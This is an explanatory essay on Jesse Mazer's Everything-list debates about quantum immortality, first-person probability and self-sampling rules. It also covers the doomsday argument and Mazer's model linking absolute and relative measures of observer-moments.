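# Jesse Mazer on quantum immortality and first-person probability

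## The Everything list and the quantum immortality debate

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person always experiences surviving, because some branch of the world always contains a survivor. Between 2001 and 2009, Jesse Mazer, a regular contributor to an email forum called the Everything list, argued about that claim and the underlying question of whether "what will I experience next?" has an objective answer. Mazer developed the ideas in posts to the list, often in reply to people who disagreed.

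The list began in January 1998, when Wei Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai suggested three papers to start from and questions such as what probabilities one should hold over which universe one is in. One of the papers, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, dealt with the doomsday argument, so reasoning about one's place among all observers was a topic on the list from the start.

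Mazer was posting to the Everything list by January 2001, in a thread called *3 possible views of "consciousness"* (2001). The fuller argument starts that September with *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness* (2001), a long reply to Jacques Mallah, who accepted many-worlds but thought quantum immortality was a blunder. In a 2003–04 thread that began as a request for a glossary of acronyms, Mazer made a proposal, which Mazer (2004) called a "pet theory" in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*. Mazer restated it in June 2005 in a thread titled "Many Pasts?", and Russell Standish (2005), a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, objected in *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM*. Mallah returned to the list in February 2009 to collect comments on a paper, *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009), and both Mazer and Standish took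 part in the discussion.

### Many worlds and the quantum gun

In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Max Tegmark (1997) takes the many-worlds interpretation to consist only of the physicist Hugh Everett's postulate that every isolated system always evolves according to the Schrödinger equation. This postulate rules out collapse, a second process that the older Copenhagen interpretation adds, in which a measurement picks out one result and the others vanish.

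Suppose an observer is about to measure the spin of an atom in the superposition α(up) + β(down). After the measurement, the Schrödinger equation gives α(up, observer saw up) + β(down, observer saw down). In many-worlds, both results occur, each with its own version of the observer, and both versions remember the same past. The squared sizes of α and β are the weights of the two branches, and the Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, equates those weights with the chances of seeing up or down. If the observer measures n such atoms with α and β equal, the final state contains 2ⁿ terms of equal weight, and in a typical term the observer has recorded what looks like a random string of ups and downs. To the observer, many-worlds therefore looks just like a world with chance in it, which also makes it hard to test.

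Tegmark could think of only one feasible experiment that would distinguish many-worlds from collapse, and it requires an experimenter willing to risk her life. A "quantum gun" measures the spin of a particle each time someone pulls its trigger. It fires a bullet if the result is "down" and only clicks if the result is "up". The experimenter first puts a sandbag in front of the barrel and has an assistant pull the trigger ten times. On either interpretation, she should expect to hear a random-sounding mixture of bangs and clicks. She then replaces the sandbag with her own head and has the assistant pull the trigger ten more times.

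If collapse is real, she should expect to hear perhaps a click or two and then nothing. Her chance of hearing ten clicks is 1 in 1,024. If many-worlds is true, the state after the first pull has two parts of equal weight, one with a click and a living experimenter and one with a shot and a dead one. She has perceptions only in the first. The gun acts within about a hundredth of a second, so a bad result kills her before she can notice it. Tegmark therefore concluded that she will hear a click with certainty on all ten pulls. On both interpretations, the assistant should expect to see her die, with odds of 1,023 to 1.

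This does not depend on stopping at ten. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) considers a similar gun over repeated trials. There are four worlds after two trials and very many after a long run, and the observer is dead in all but one.

### From one gun to every death

Quantum immortality extends the argument from the contrived case of the gun to ordinary dangers such as cancer and car crashes. Illnesses and accidents consist of quantum events, like everything else, so there is always some branch of tiny weight in which the person survives. In that sense, as Mallah puts it when setting out the view, all threats are quantum threats. Since nobody can experience being dead, it seems to follow that one's own experience will go on forever. LessWrong's *Quantum Immortality* states a premise that people often leave out, pattern identity theory, which holds that a person is a pattern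 and survives in whatever continues that pattern. According to Mallah, most advocates go further and count it as survival if any mind, at any time, resembles a later version of one's present mind, even if no causal link connects the two.

Tegmark did not take this step. In a comment that Mallah reprints, he granted that if the argument had no flaw, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet. (Mallah and Mazer also disputed this argument from one's present age.) But Tegmark thought the argument failed because ordinary dying is gradual. The gun works because it kills abruptly, whereas ordinary dying passes through a range of states with less and less self-awareness. Brain cells give out a few at a time, and he described the end as an anticlimax, "sort of like when an amoeba croaks."

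Mallah agreed with Tegmark's conclusion but rejected his reason. Branches in which someone fades do not remove the branches in which the same person stays fully conscious, so if those were enough to guarantee survival before, they still are. In the list thread on Mallah's paper, Standish (2009) read Tegmark's remark as a description of what quantum immortality would be like, not as an argument against it. Mallah replied that Tegmark had written "final death". Standish has a point, at least for someone who already believes that none of one's expectations should go to branches where one is dead. That person must still divide their expectations among the branches where some experience remains, and in extreme old age the branches with the most weight are those where the mind is slightly dimmer than before. The most likely future is then a long fade, and a series of miraculous recoveries is very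 unlikely. Tegmark's objection does not settle whether the fade ever ends in a complete loss of consciousness.

### Observer-moments and measure

The list needed a unit smaller than a person for this debate, so Mazer, Mallah and the others assigned probabilities to observer-moments. An observer-moment is one brief stretch of one observer's experience. Measure is the weight that a theory gives to a branch or an observer-moment, and it works like a probability or a relative frequency. Mallah uses the term to mean the amount of consciousness, which is comparable to a head count of minds and proportional to a branch's weight under the Born rule. Mazer, who held that first-person probabilities are objective, took measure to mean the probability of being one observer-moment rather than another.

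Mallah's argument against the gun experiment distinguishes measure from what he calls effective probability, which is the measure of the minds that see an outcome divided by the measure of all minds. In everyday quantum events nobody dies, so the total stays fixed and the two rise and fall together. When the gun fires, the total drops by half. The measure of the surviving branch stays the same, but 100% of the remaining experimenters heard a click because the total has shrunk. Mallah therefore considers one pull of the trigger equivalent, for all practical purposes, to a 50% chance of death.

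Mallah imagines a version of the experiment in which the bullets kill slowly, over several minutes. During that time, some copies of the experimenter would be unharmed and others would be bleeding, and everybody would agree that the experiment had been a bad idea. He argues that when the bleeding copies die, their consciousness does not jump into the others. The survivors are physically identical to those of an instant death, so the instant version cannot have turned out any better. Mallah rejects both assumptions needed to conclude otherwise, that a consciousness follows one track at random and that it chooses only among tracks that continue.

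Supporters of many-worlds still disagree about quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent preprint, puts Tegmark's paper on one side and Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace on the other, and argues that rejecting quantum immortality commits the second side to more than it admits. It sets slow deaths aside by considering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill without warning. Papineau holds that a survivor learns that *I* am the one who survived, and that many-worlds did not make this any more likely. The preprint replies that this is news only if I could have turned out to be somebody else, and that with no experience on the other branch there is nobody else I could have been, unless personal identity is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. Carroll and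 Wallace do not want to accept such facts, though Mazer was willing to.

### Self-sampling and the doomsday argument

A measure over observer-moments is of little use without a rule for reasoning with it. The best-known candidate is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that one should reason as if one were a random sample from some reference class, meaning the set of observers among whom one might have found oneself. Its most famous consequence is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter found first but did not publish. Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument* that the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989.

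Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, gives a version with round numbers. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either 100 billion humans will ever have lived, or 100 trillion will, and before considering one's own position one thinks the two equally likely. Now number all humans in order of birth. Something like 50 billion people have been born so far, which puts anyone alive today within the first 100 billion. (The exact rank makes no difference so long as both hypotheses have room for it.) If one is a random sample from all humans, the chance of having precisely this rank is 1 in 10¹¹ on the smaller total and 1 in 10¹⁴ on the larger. The evidence therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

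P(smaller total, given the rank) = (½ × 10⁻¹¹) / (½ × 10⁻¹¹ + ½ × 10⁻¹⁴) = 1000/1001,

or about 99.9%. An even bet on humanity's future has become near-certainty that most humans who will ever live have already been born or soon will be.

Schwarz finds this argument weak as stated, because there are far more than two possibilities and we know a good deal about humanity besides our birth rank, including that its numbers have been growing. In his cleaner case, we have built a device that will either destroy everyone or secure our survival for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. Equal prior probabilities for the two outcomes are plainly right here, yet the same steps still imply that the digit almost certainly has the fatal value. That seems absurd, and the fault now lies in the self-sampling step.

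One way to avoid the doomsday conclusion is to adopt the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends the rule and shows that it exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so the fact that one exists moves the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Learning one's birth rank then moves them back to even, which leaves the chance of doom at whatever one had estimated from ordinary evidence about threats such as asteroids and weapons. Leslie and Bostrom both reject the rule.

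Olum also points out that, under the many-worlds interpretation, if a quantum event decides between the short future and the long one, both futures exist, each with its full set of people. Even defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it fails in that case. The danger we are in would therefore depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, which Olum takes as a reason to distrust the argument.

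### Two rules for the next moment

The SSA samples observers. The Everything list reasoned in observer-moments, so it was natural to sample those instead, which can be done in two ways. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), one reasons as if one's observer-moment were picked at random from all observer-moments, each weighted by its absolute measure, the probability of being that observer-moment at all. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), one reasons as if one's next observer-moment were picked at random from only the possible successors of the present one. Standish adds that the RSSA still uses absolute measure once, for the moment of birth.

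The ASSA and RSSA give very different probabilities for the quantum gun. If the only observer-moments counted are one before the first pull and one after each of the ten pulls, their weights are 1, ½, ¼, and so on down to 1/1,024. Under the ASSA, the chance of being the observer-moment that has just heard a tenth click is its weight divided by the sum of all eleven weights, or 1 in 2,047. Under the RSSA, the probabilities are calculated from the current observer-moment. The first moment's only successor is the one that hears a click, so that successor has probability 1, and the same holds at every later pull. The chance of hearing all ten clicks is therefore 1.

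The same reasoning applies to old age, though the losses are less regular. The branches in which someone reaches 150 have very little total weight, so under the ASSA moments of being 150 are very rare, and one should not expect to find oneself in one. Under the RSSA that rarity doesn't matter. Someone aged 149 has successor moments, and death is not one of them, so it seems that nobody ever experiences dying.

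The list argued over this choice for years. Both abbreviations were in use by 1999, when Mallah called the ASSA a tautology and the RSSA an error, and Standish (1999) replied that each simply makes explicit the set from which one samples. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, gave up the ASSA. Quentin Anciaux, answering Mallah in 2009, called the idea of an absolute measure nonsense. Standish argued that a theory can contain both absolute and relative measures but that the two rules for sampling from them are incompatible, whereas Mazer wanted to keep both.

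## First-person probability, self-sampling and the doomsday argument

Mazer and Mallah's dispute about probability was also a dispute about consciousness. Mazer could keep both rules only if questions such as "which observer-moment am I?" and "what will I experience next?" have true answers, but Mallah thought the answers depended mostly on how one defines "you".

### Three views of consciousness

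Mazer (2001), in *Conditional probability & continuity of consciousness*, listed three positions on consciousness. The first is that consciousness is not real. Calling something conscious is then a matter of taste, like calling it cute (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example), and the only facts are third-person facts, which anyone could in principle check from outside. The second is that moments of experience are real but separate, so the feeling of continuity is mistaken. The third is that experience and its continuity are both real, though a stream of experience may split or merge when a world branches or a machine copies someone. Mazer preferred the third, the only one on which the question "what will I experience next?" has a factual answer.

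Earlier that year, in an exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec, Mazer had argued against the idea that consciousness is a matter of taste. Moravec held that whether a system is conscious depends on how one interprets it, and that even a rock can be interpreted as running any computation. Mazer replied that it makes no sense to imagine two universes with the same physical events and the same experiences that differ only in whether Shakespeare is "really" a better writer than Danielle Steel. He argued that consciousness is different from literary merit because it does seem to make sense to imagine a universe physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything. This is weak evidence, because a physicalist will say that such a universe only seems possible, and Mazer allowed that the right theory of consciousness might rule it out.

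Mazer had a better argument. Many possible worlds share our history up to now and then stop following physical laws. Mazer asked why, if everything is a matter of interpretation, you couldn't choose an interpretation that exempts you from gravity and become Superman. Nobody can do that, so something other than our choices must make lawless experiences (the list called them "white rabbits") unlikely. Mazer concluded that reality includes an objective measure over experiences. But this doesn't support continuity, since someone who believes only in separate moments can also believe that most of them are orderly.

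Mazer offered no comparable argument for continuity, and told Mallah that it might be a kind of illusion, though Mazer did not see how anyone could be sure that it was. Even if continuity is real, it does not imply immortality, because a stream of experience could still end.

### Heaven, hell and the meaning of "me"

The disagreement is easiest to see in a case without quantum mechanics or death. Mazer imagines stepping into a machine that will make two copies, one in heaven and one in hell. If each copy's first moment has a 50% probability given Mazer's present moment, Mazer would step in with the suspense of waiting for a coin to land.

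Mallah answered that this depends on the definition of "you". He said that one copy will be happy and the other sad, and he assumed that Mazer would care about both and so should rate the prospect as about even overall. Mazer objected that this makes the answer depend on one's own preferences, when nobody could escape hell by deciding that only the copy in heaven counts as "me".

Mallah can agree with that, because on his account a copy suffers in hell under every definition. But he denies that there is a further fact, beyond the two copies and what each feels, about which one the original person became. It is hard to see what could reveal such a fact, because the copy in heaven will report having ended up in heaven and the copy in hell will report having ended up in hell, whichever one the original supposedly became.

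Mallah still held this view in 2009, when Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, described two computers running the same minute of someone's experience in parallel. An operator then switches both off and starts a third computer from the saved data. Papaioannou thought that a person living through the first minute must be on one of the first two computers and would certainly be on the third a minute later. Mallah said this was a matter of definition, since one could say that both earlier runs are the same person as the later one, or that only the run that supplied the data is. He added that nothing is random about one's future versions in many-worlds, and that decisions about them require a "Caring Measure".

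Wei Dai went further than Mallah, who still regarded measure as an objective amount of consciousness. Dai came to treat it as a statement of what one cares about. In his main example, a mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's mind into a computer. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner guesses correctly whether it shows 0. If it shows 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner before the guess, and they all think and answer alike. The ten equally likely worlds then contain 100 prisoners in total, 91 of them in the world where the die shows 0, so the ASSA gives that result a probability of 0.91. But the answer "not 0" supports the family in nine of the ten worlds, and Dai would give that answer.

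Papaioannou pointed out that the scientist copies the prisoner but not the family. If the prize were instead a comfort for each copy that answered correctly, "0" would reward 91 copies and "not 0" only nine. The programmer Hal Finney asked about copies that lived apart for hours or days before answering. He thought each would surely believe it was probably in the larger group, but would still bet the other way for the family's sake. Dai agreed, and asked why anyone should bother with a probability that they then ignore. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai concluded more broadly that without sampling there is no need for an objective measure to sample from, so the weights can be subjective and express how much one cares about each outcome.

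Finney had resisted this idea years earlier, in the thread *relevance of the real measure* (2001). He argued that people have to live through the consequences of their choices, and that measure governs which consequences they are likely to experience, so they cannot set it as they please. Mazer sided with Finney. When George Levy complained that the ASSA assumes an objective reality, Mazer replied that objective probabilities for one's next experience assume it too, and that a "truly subjective" approach would be like Dai's.

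Dai's game shows that the best bet on someone else's behalf can differ from the best guess about where one is. But it doesn't settle what the prisoner should expect to see when the scientist uncovers the die, which is the kind of question Mazer was asking.

### Psychophysical laws

In February 2009, Mazer suggested that debates about quantum immortality often fail because people don't state their philosophy of mind, and asked Mallah about the views of the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers holds that every physical event, including everything people say and do, has a purely physical cause. But he also holds that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are something over and above brain states, and that "psychophysical laws" may connect the two. Mazer argued that such laws, if they exist, might also combine with a physical measure on brain states to fix the probability of experiencing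 one branch or copy rather than another. Quantum immortality would then depend on whether a mind is certain to have a next observer-moment whenever a suitable next brain state exists somewhere.

These laws would have to settle which processes make an experience more probable. Mazer had written in 2001 that running a simulation of a mind twice makes its experiences more probable, while playing a recording twice does not. Mazer classed a lookup table, a stored list of replies to every possible input, with the recordings, because the only way to build one is to run the simulation on every input and save the results. Mazer attributed the difference to the system's "causal structure" but admitted having no precise definition of the term. Moravec saw no justification for the distinction.

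Mallah replied that Chalmers was wrong. He argued that if qualia have no influence on what he thinks and says, something else makes him say he has them, and he has no reason to believe that he has the "true" ones. He described himself as a reductive computationalist, meaning that he takes a mind to be nothing more than certain computations. He added that dualism places few limits on what can happen, but that anyone who applies Occam's razor to it should expect much the same things as someone who rejects it. His arguments from measure against immortality should therefore hold with or without dualism.

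Mallah's objection to Chalmers applies even more strongly to Mazer's extension of Chalmers's view. If physical causes explain all behaviour, what the two copies from the machine say doesn't depend on the laws of "becoming", so their reports can't be evidence for any such law. Mazer could point to the orderliness of experience, but that bears on which moments are probable, not on whether one leads to another.

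Mazer has to assume that some facts are not physical, and that laws govern the passage between moments as well as what each moment is like. Chalmers's laws, as Mazer described them, cover only the link between brain states and experiences. Mallah has to assume that a full physical description leaves nothing out, and that there is a correct way to count computations, since otherwise his "amount of consciousness" has no definite value. Dai needs none of these assumptions, but without them he has no objective sense in which white rabbits are improbable.

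### Self-sampling as a guessing rule

Mazer also asked Mallah what it could mean to reason as if one had an equal chance of being any observer-moment. Mallah answered that he wants a guessing procedure that makes the largest possible fraction of its users right. He said that a uniform prior over observer-moments does this without any "soul-hopping".

Mazer doubted that one could justify the rule from a third-person standpoint, because it works only when a person applies it to their own observer-moment. If we treat Adam and Eve, the first two people, as a random sample, the doomsday calculation implies that the human race will almost certainly be tiny. This is a mistake, because we chose them for coming early. Mallah's rule allows for this case. If 100 billion people each guess that they are not among the first 1%, 99 billion are right, and Adam and Eve are among the billion who are wrong.

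Mazer's other objection, the problem of the reference class, was harder to answer. A rule that makes most of its users right has to specify who its users are. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, looked for a way around this problem. Dai noted that most proposals would exclude a non-sentient oracle from the reference class, yet such an oracle could still use a theory of everything by simulating all possible worlds and finding the places where it is about to answer the same question. Mazer instead proposed weighting the members of the class by how conscious they are.

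### Two batches of people

Mazer's argument for weighting starts with 1,000 people created in two batches, one of 950 and one of 50. A coin flip decides which batch is male and which is female. Someone who finds that he is male, and who reasons as a random sample from all 1,000, had a 95% chance of being male if the large batch is male and a 5% chance if it is female. The two results of the flip were equally likely beforehand, so

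P(large batch is male, given that I am male) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%.

Mallah's rule gives the same answer. If everyone guesses that the large batch is of their own sex, 950 of the 1,000 people are right, whichever way the coin landed.

Now suppose that the females have no brains, or are marble statues. Nobody could have found themselves to be a statue, so the man was certain to find himself male on either result, and the probability falls back to 50%. Mazer thought that consciousness should count by degrees in the same way. Mazer gave no figures for the cases in between, but they are easy to work out. Let each male have weight 1 and each female weight w. The chance of being male is 950/(950 + 50w) if the large batch is male and 50/(50 + 950w) if the small one is. With w = 0.1 these come to about 0.995 and 0.345, and

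0.995 / (0.995 + 0.345) ≈ 74%.

The self-indication assumption gives a different set of answers.

| Weight of each female | Large batch is male, under SSA | Large batch is male, under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |

SIA first favours each result of the coin flip in proportion to the total weight of observers it produces, which is 950 + 50w for one result and 50 + 950w for the other. Those totals cancel the denominators above and leave odds of 950 to 50, whatever w is. Mazer's example therefore presupposes SSA, and someone who accepts SIA will see no drop from 95% to explain. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues against rejecting SIA, on the grounds that anyone who does so must accept the doomsday argument as sound.

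The example also works only if the coin landed just one way. If the flip is a quantum event and many-worlds is true, both results occur in branches of equal weight. Together the two branches contain 1,000 males, 950 of them in the branch where the large batch is male, so the answer is 95% even under self-sampling, with or without the statues. This is awkward for Mazer, who was inclined to suppose that all possible experiences exist.

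Mazer also applied the weighting to animals. In a universe with 999 minds of insect-level complexity and one human-level mind, Mazer thought that the chance of being the human might be much greater than 1 in 1,000. It would be one half if the human mind had 999 times the weight of an insect's. Mazer did not think it was just luck to be a member of probably the most intelligent species ever to live on Earth, given how far other animals have outnumbered us. But a narrower reference class, limited to beings able to ask the question, would explain this equally well. Mazer recognised that complexity can't be the only factor in the weight, because a white-rabbit moment may be just as complex as a normal one.

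Bostrom considered a similar idea in a footnote to *Observation Selection Theory*. He asked, without answering, whether observer-moments with more clarity, intensity or focus should be more likely to be selected, and whether people should then expect to find themselves among the more lucid thinkers about anthropic reasoning.

### What Mazer made of the doomsday argument

Weighting people by consciousness does not avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. If people born early and people born late are about equally conscious, the weights cancel and the calculation gives the same result.

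Bostrom avoided the doomsday shift by letting different observer-moments use different reference classes. In his example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a black-bearded observer either way, adding a white-bearded one if the coin lands heads. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Counting one observer-moment per hour, knowing that one's beard is black occupies one of the two moments on tails and one of the four on heads. If all the moments belong to one class, the black-bearded observer's confidence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3, the same kind of shift as in the doomsday argument. If the moment of knowing belongs to a class of its own, the confidence stays at 1/2. Mazer could not use this solution because he put all observer-moments in a single reference class, weighted by absolute measure.

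Mazer did not think this sampling had to be a real event. Mazer wrote in 2004 that reasoning *as if* one were a random human can lead to useful conclusions without believing that God assigned pre-existing souls to bodies at random. This is closer to Mallah's guessing rule than to Mazer's 2001 position, which Mazer had described to Mallah, that absolute measure was the actual probability of being a given observer-moment.

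In September 2007, Mazer suggested two ways in which our moments could be typical without doom being near. The simpler one borrows Bostrom's simulation argument. We may already be living in a vast future civilization that runs detailed simulations of its past. We would then be wrong about how many people came before us, and the true number might put doomsday far off.

The other idea, which Mazer called "pretty farfetched", concerns uploaded minds that want to merge. Brains store knowledge in such individual ways that one could not simply copy mind A's concepts into mind B. Perhaps B would have to connect itself to A's neural network and replay A's whole life, adapting as it went, without access to its own memories. The replay might feel exactly like the original life. If mind C later absorbed B in the same way, it would have to live through B's replay of A as well. The lives of the earliest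 uploads could therefore recur many times and make up a large share of all observer-moments.

Both ideas keep self-sampling but change what we know about our position. The merging idea needs a lot of repetition, as Schwarz's round numbers show. Suppose that, if the total is the larger one of 100 trillion humans, later minds replay each of the first 100 billion lives 999 times. About half of all experienced lives would then feel like early ones, compared with all of them if the total is the smaller one, so the evidence for doom would fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1. With only a handful of replays per life, the argument would weaken only slightly.

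Mazer's motive was partly personal. The same reasoning applies to a single life. If my present moment is typical, I probably don't have many times more years ahead of me than behind me, but quantum immortality implies that I do. Mazer found both arguments plausible and thought they were compatible only if beings with endless lives keep having experiences of having lived for just a few decades.

Günther Greindl of the University of Vienna objected to the whole approach. He wrote that someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 10 million can only say that the win was unlikely and happened anyway. In the same way, an improbable observer-moment still occurs, and whoever is having it can conclude nothing about where it lies in the distribution. The lottery analogy doesn't quite support this, because a winner who did not know whether the odds had been 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million would have good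 reason to favour 1 in 10. Greindl's stronger point is that lottery players know how the draw works, while nobody knows that observer-moments come from a draw at all.

### Dualism in two steps

Mazer's last complaint was about theories that bring in observers at the end. Mazer described a common procedure on the list, in which one first finds a measure on all universes, whether or not they could support observers, and then adds the anthropic principle, that one is more likely to find oneself in a universe with many observers than in one with few. Finney had used it to estimate how likely we are to find ourselves with no other intelligent life within communicating distance. Mazer accepted the procedure as a shortcut but objected to it as the final form of a theory of everything, because it has one rule for the physical world and another for minds. Mazer thought that theories like Tegmark's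 repeated the old division between mind and body, and wanted a single measure on observer-moments that already took the anthropic principle into account.

Mallah can easily reply that if minds are computations, the second step just counts physical systems of a certain kind, which is no more dualist than counting planets with oceans. The charge holds only against people who think consciousness is something beyond the physical, as Mazer did. The psychophysical laws Mazer proposed in January 2001 and again in 2009 also take two steps, starting from a physical measure on patterns or brain states and converting it into probabilities of experience. To avoid the same charge, Mazer would have to derive the measure from observer-moments alone.

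## Mazer's model of two linked probabilities

Mazer's proposal needs one probability for being a given observer-moment and another for passing from one observer-moment to the next. In August 2001 Mallah argued that there was no room for the second. Let M(B) be the total measure of the observer-moments that have some characteristic B. The chance of A given B is then

p(A|B) = M(A and B) / M(B),

which leaves nothing more to specify. In Mallah's example, B is "I think I'm Bob" and A is "I think I'm in the USA at 12:00 today". One divides the measure of the moments that contain both thoughts by the measure of all the moments in which someone thinks he is Bob.

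Mazer replied with the example of a survey, where knowing what fraction of a population is over 5 feet tall and what fraction weighs over 150 pounds doesn't tell you how many of the tall people are heavy. This reply fails because Bob has both thoughts in the same moment, and Mallah can count such moments directly. Mazer made a better point about pairs of moments. Bob now and Bob a second from now are different observer-moments, and knowing how much measure each one has doesn't tell you which follows which. A theory could therefore add what Mazer called a "conditional measure" on ordered pairs of moments, or on longer chains. Mallah's formula would still hold if M covered pairs too, since the chance of passing from y to x would be the measure of "y, then x" divided by the measure of y.

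The idea is mathematically coherent, though Mallah said it wasn't. Matthew Donald had already published a theory of this kind in 1999, for observers in quantum mechanics. It defines both a probability that an observer exists and a probability of moving from the observer's present structure to a given extension of it. Mallah could fairly object that the extra probabilities need not correspond to anything in nature.

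### The water tanks

Mazer first pictured the two probabilities as a network of rivers, but by June 2005 had replaced the rivers with tanks that constantly pump water into one another. A tank stands for an observer-moment and a water molecule for an observer. The amount of water in a tank is its absolute measure, because a molecule picked at random from the whole system is more likely to come from a tank with more water. The pumping rates give the relative measure. If a tank pumps twice as fast into one neighbour as into another, its molecules are twice as likely to go to the first.

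In most such systems the levels would rise and fall. Mazer found that implausible for observer-moments, since it would take a single clock for the whole multiverse, with the chance of being a given moment changing as the clock ran. So each tank must take in water as fast as it pumps water out:

p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(y → x).

Suppose that tanks A, B and C hold 40, 40 and 20 litres. At each step A sends all its water to B, B sends half to A and half to C, and C sends everything to A. Then A receives 20 litres from B and 20 from C, B receives 40 from A, and C receives 20 from B, so the levels never change. The absolute measures of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but a molecule in A is certain to go to B next.

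Mazer had reached the same condition in February 2004 by a different argument. He considered picking an observer-moment at random by absolute measure, then picking its successor by relative measure. In his view, the chance of ending up at a given observer-moment x should equal the chance of picking x directly, because a person's present moment is also the "next" moment of an earlier one, and a theory shouldn't give it two different probabilities.

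Saibal Mitra, another list member, thought that absolute measure was enough. According to Mitra, if S′ is a state that remembers being in state S an hour ago, the chance of going from S to S′ is P(S′)/P(S). Mazer objected that this breaks the equilibrium condition. (If one applies the ratio to every pair among three moments, the flows into a moment A add up to three times P(A).) Mazer also argued that there are more unknowns than equations. Three moments have nine transition probabilities. The probabilities leaving each moment must add up to 1, which leaves six unknowns, and equilibrium supplies only three equations. In fact, only two of those equations are independent, which makes Mazer's case stronger.

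Mitra conceded that absolute measure doesn't fully fix relative measure, but said that his ratio was for states with only one possible past and that anything else involves amnesia. With a single predecessor y, the sum in the equilibrium condition has only one term, so the condition rearranges to p(y → x) = p(x)/p(y), which is Mitra's formula. The two therefore agree about a life that only branches, but disagree about streams that merge or stop. Just before certain death, no later state remembers the present one, so Mitra's ratio has no meaning there. Mazer still required the probabilities of what comes next to add up to 1 at every moment, including that one. Mitra thought that people arrive at quantum immortality by treating the conditional probability as fundamental.

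Mitra added that the absolute probabilities can, however, be inferred from the transition probabilities. The list of absolute measures is an eigenvector of the table of transitions with eigenvalue 1, meaning that applying the table leaves the list unchanged. Mazer put the condition in the same terms in 2005. But if the tanks form two groups with no pipes between them, any division of the water between the groups is stable. A unique answer needs some flow between all lives, however slight, and Mazer had suggested in 2001 that the chance of passing between any two moments might never be exactly zero.

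### Similarity and page ranking

The equilibrium condition limits the flows but doesn't determine them. Mazer had sketched a way to do so in the glossary thread. In January 2004 Bruno Marchal, a list member who hoped to derive physics from the theory of computation, brought the post up again. He said the idea deserved to be developed, but he couldn't see how it saved the ASSA, the rule of treating one's observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. Mazer replied with two rules.

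Under the passing rule, the chance of becoming x depends on how similar x is to the present moment and on x's absolute measure. Mazer's next experience is unlikely to be that of George W. Bush in the White House, because Bush's memories and personality are too different from Mazer's. It is also unlikely to be a conversation with an intelligent white rabbit, because such moments have little absolute measure, even though the person having them might be very like Mazer.

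The ranking rule works in the opposite direction, giving a moment more absolute measure if many high-measure moments are strongly linked to it as their likely next or past experience. Mazer compared this to Google, which ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it.

A thought experiment in Mazer's 2001 reply to Mallah partly motivated the ranking rule. A machine duplicates a person, with one copy in Moscow and one in Washington. A year later, someone duplicates the Washington copy 1,000 times if a Democrat wins the US presidency, or the Moscow copy 1,000 times if a Republican does. Almost all the descendants will then remember arriving in the city that matches the winner. Mazer thought this might make the traveller more likely to arrive there. If so, the traveller could guess the result a year early by noticing the city, though nobody else could use the prediction. A reader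 who finds this consequence absurd has a reason to reject the ranking rule, at least where the links come from the future.

Each rule takes the other's output as its input. Mazer hoped that together they would allow only one solution, so that nobody would have to choose a measure arbitrarily. In a reply to George Levy, Mazer expressed the rules as two unknown functions, F and G. F gives the relative measure of a pair of moments from the formal properties of both and the absolute measure of the target. G gives the absolute measure of a moment from its relative measures. A theory of consciousness would have to supply both functions, and Mazer admitted having no idea where to begin on such a theory. Mazer likened the problem to solving N simultaneous equations in N variables, but such systems do not always have a unique solution. For example, x² = 1 has two solutions, and x² = −1 has none among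 the real numbers.

### Testing the similarity equations

Finney asked in June 2005 how one would actually calculate the transitions, and Mazer offered a formula:

p(y → x) = S(y → x) p(x),

where S measures how similar x is to y. Mazer then wrote out the equilibrium condition for three moments, A, B and C. With x running over all three, the equation for A amounts to

Σ_x p(A) S(A → x) p(x) = p(A).

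Dividing by p(A) leaves Σ_x S(A → x) p(x) = 1. This and the matching equations for B and C form three linear equations in three unknowns. Mazer suggested that a given table of similarities might allow only one set of absolute measures, from which all the relative measures would follow.

The test that follows is not from the list. Mazer's printed equation adds up the flows out of A. The equilibrium condition, which Mazer had written correctly two days earlier, adds up the flows into A. In general form, the printed equations are

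Σ_x S(y → x) p(x) = 1 for every y,

and they only make the chances of what follows y add up to 1. Equilibrium needs

Σ_y S(y → x) p(y) = 1 for every x.

A working model has to satisfy both, which makes 2N equations for N unknowns.

The two sets of equations agree if S is symmetric, so that x is as similar to y as y is to x. This is the natural meaning of "similar", and it fits the suggestion of Eric Hawthorne, another list member, that two states are alike to the extent that they share information. But then the flow from y to x, p(y) S p(x), equals the flow from x to y. Experience would pass from the end of breakfast to the beginning as often as the reverse, so it would have no direction in time.

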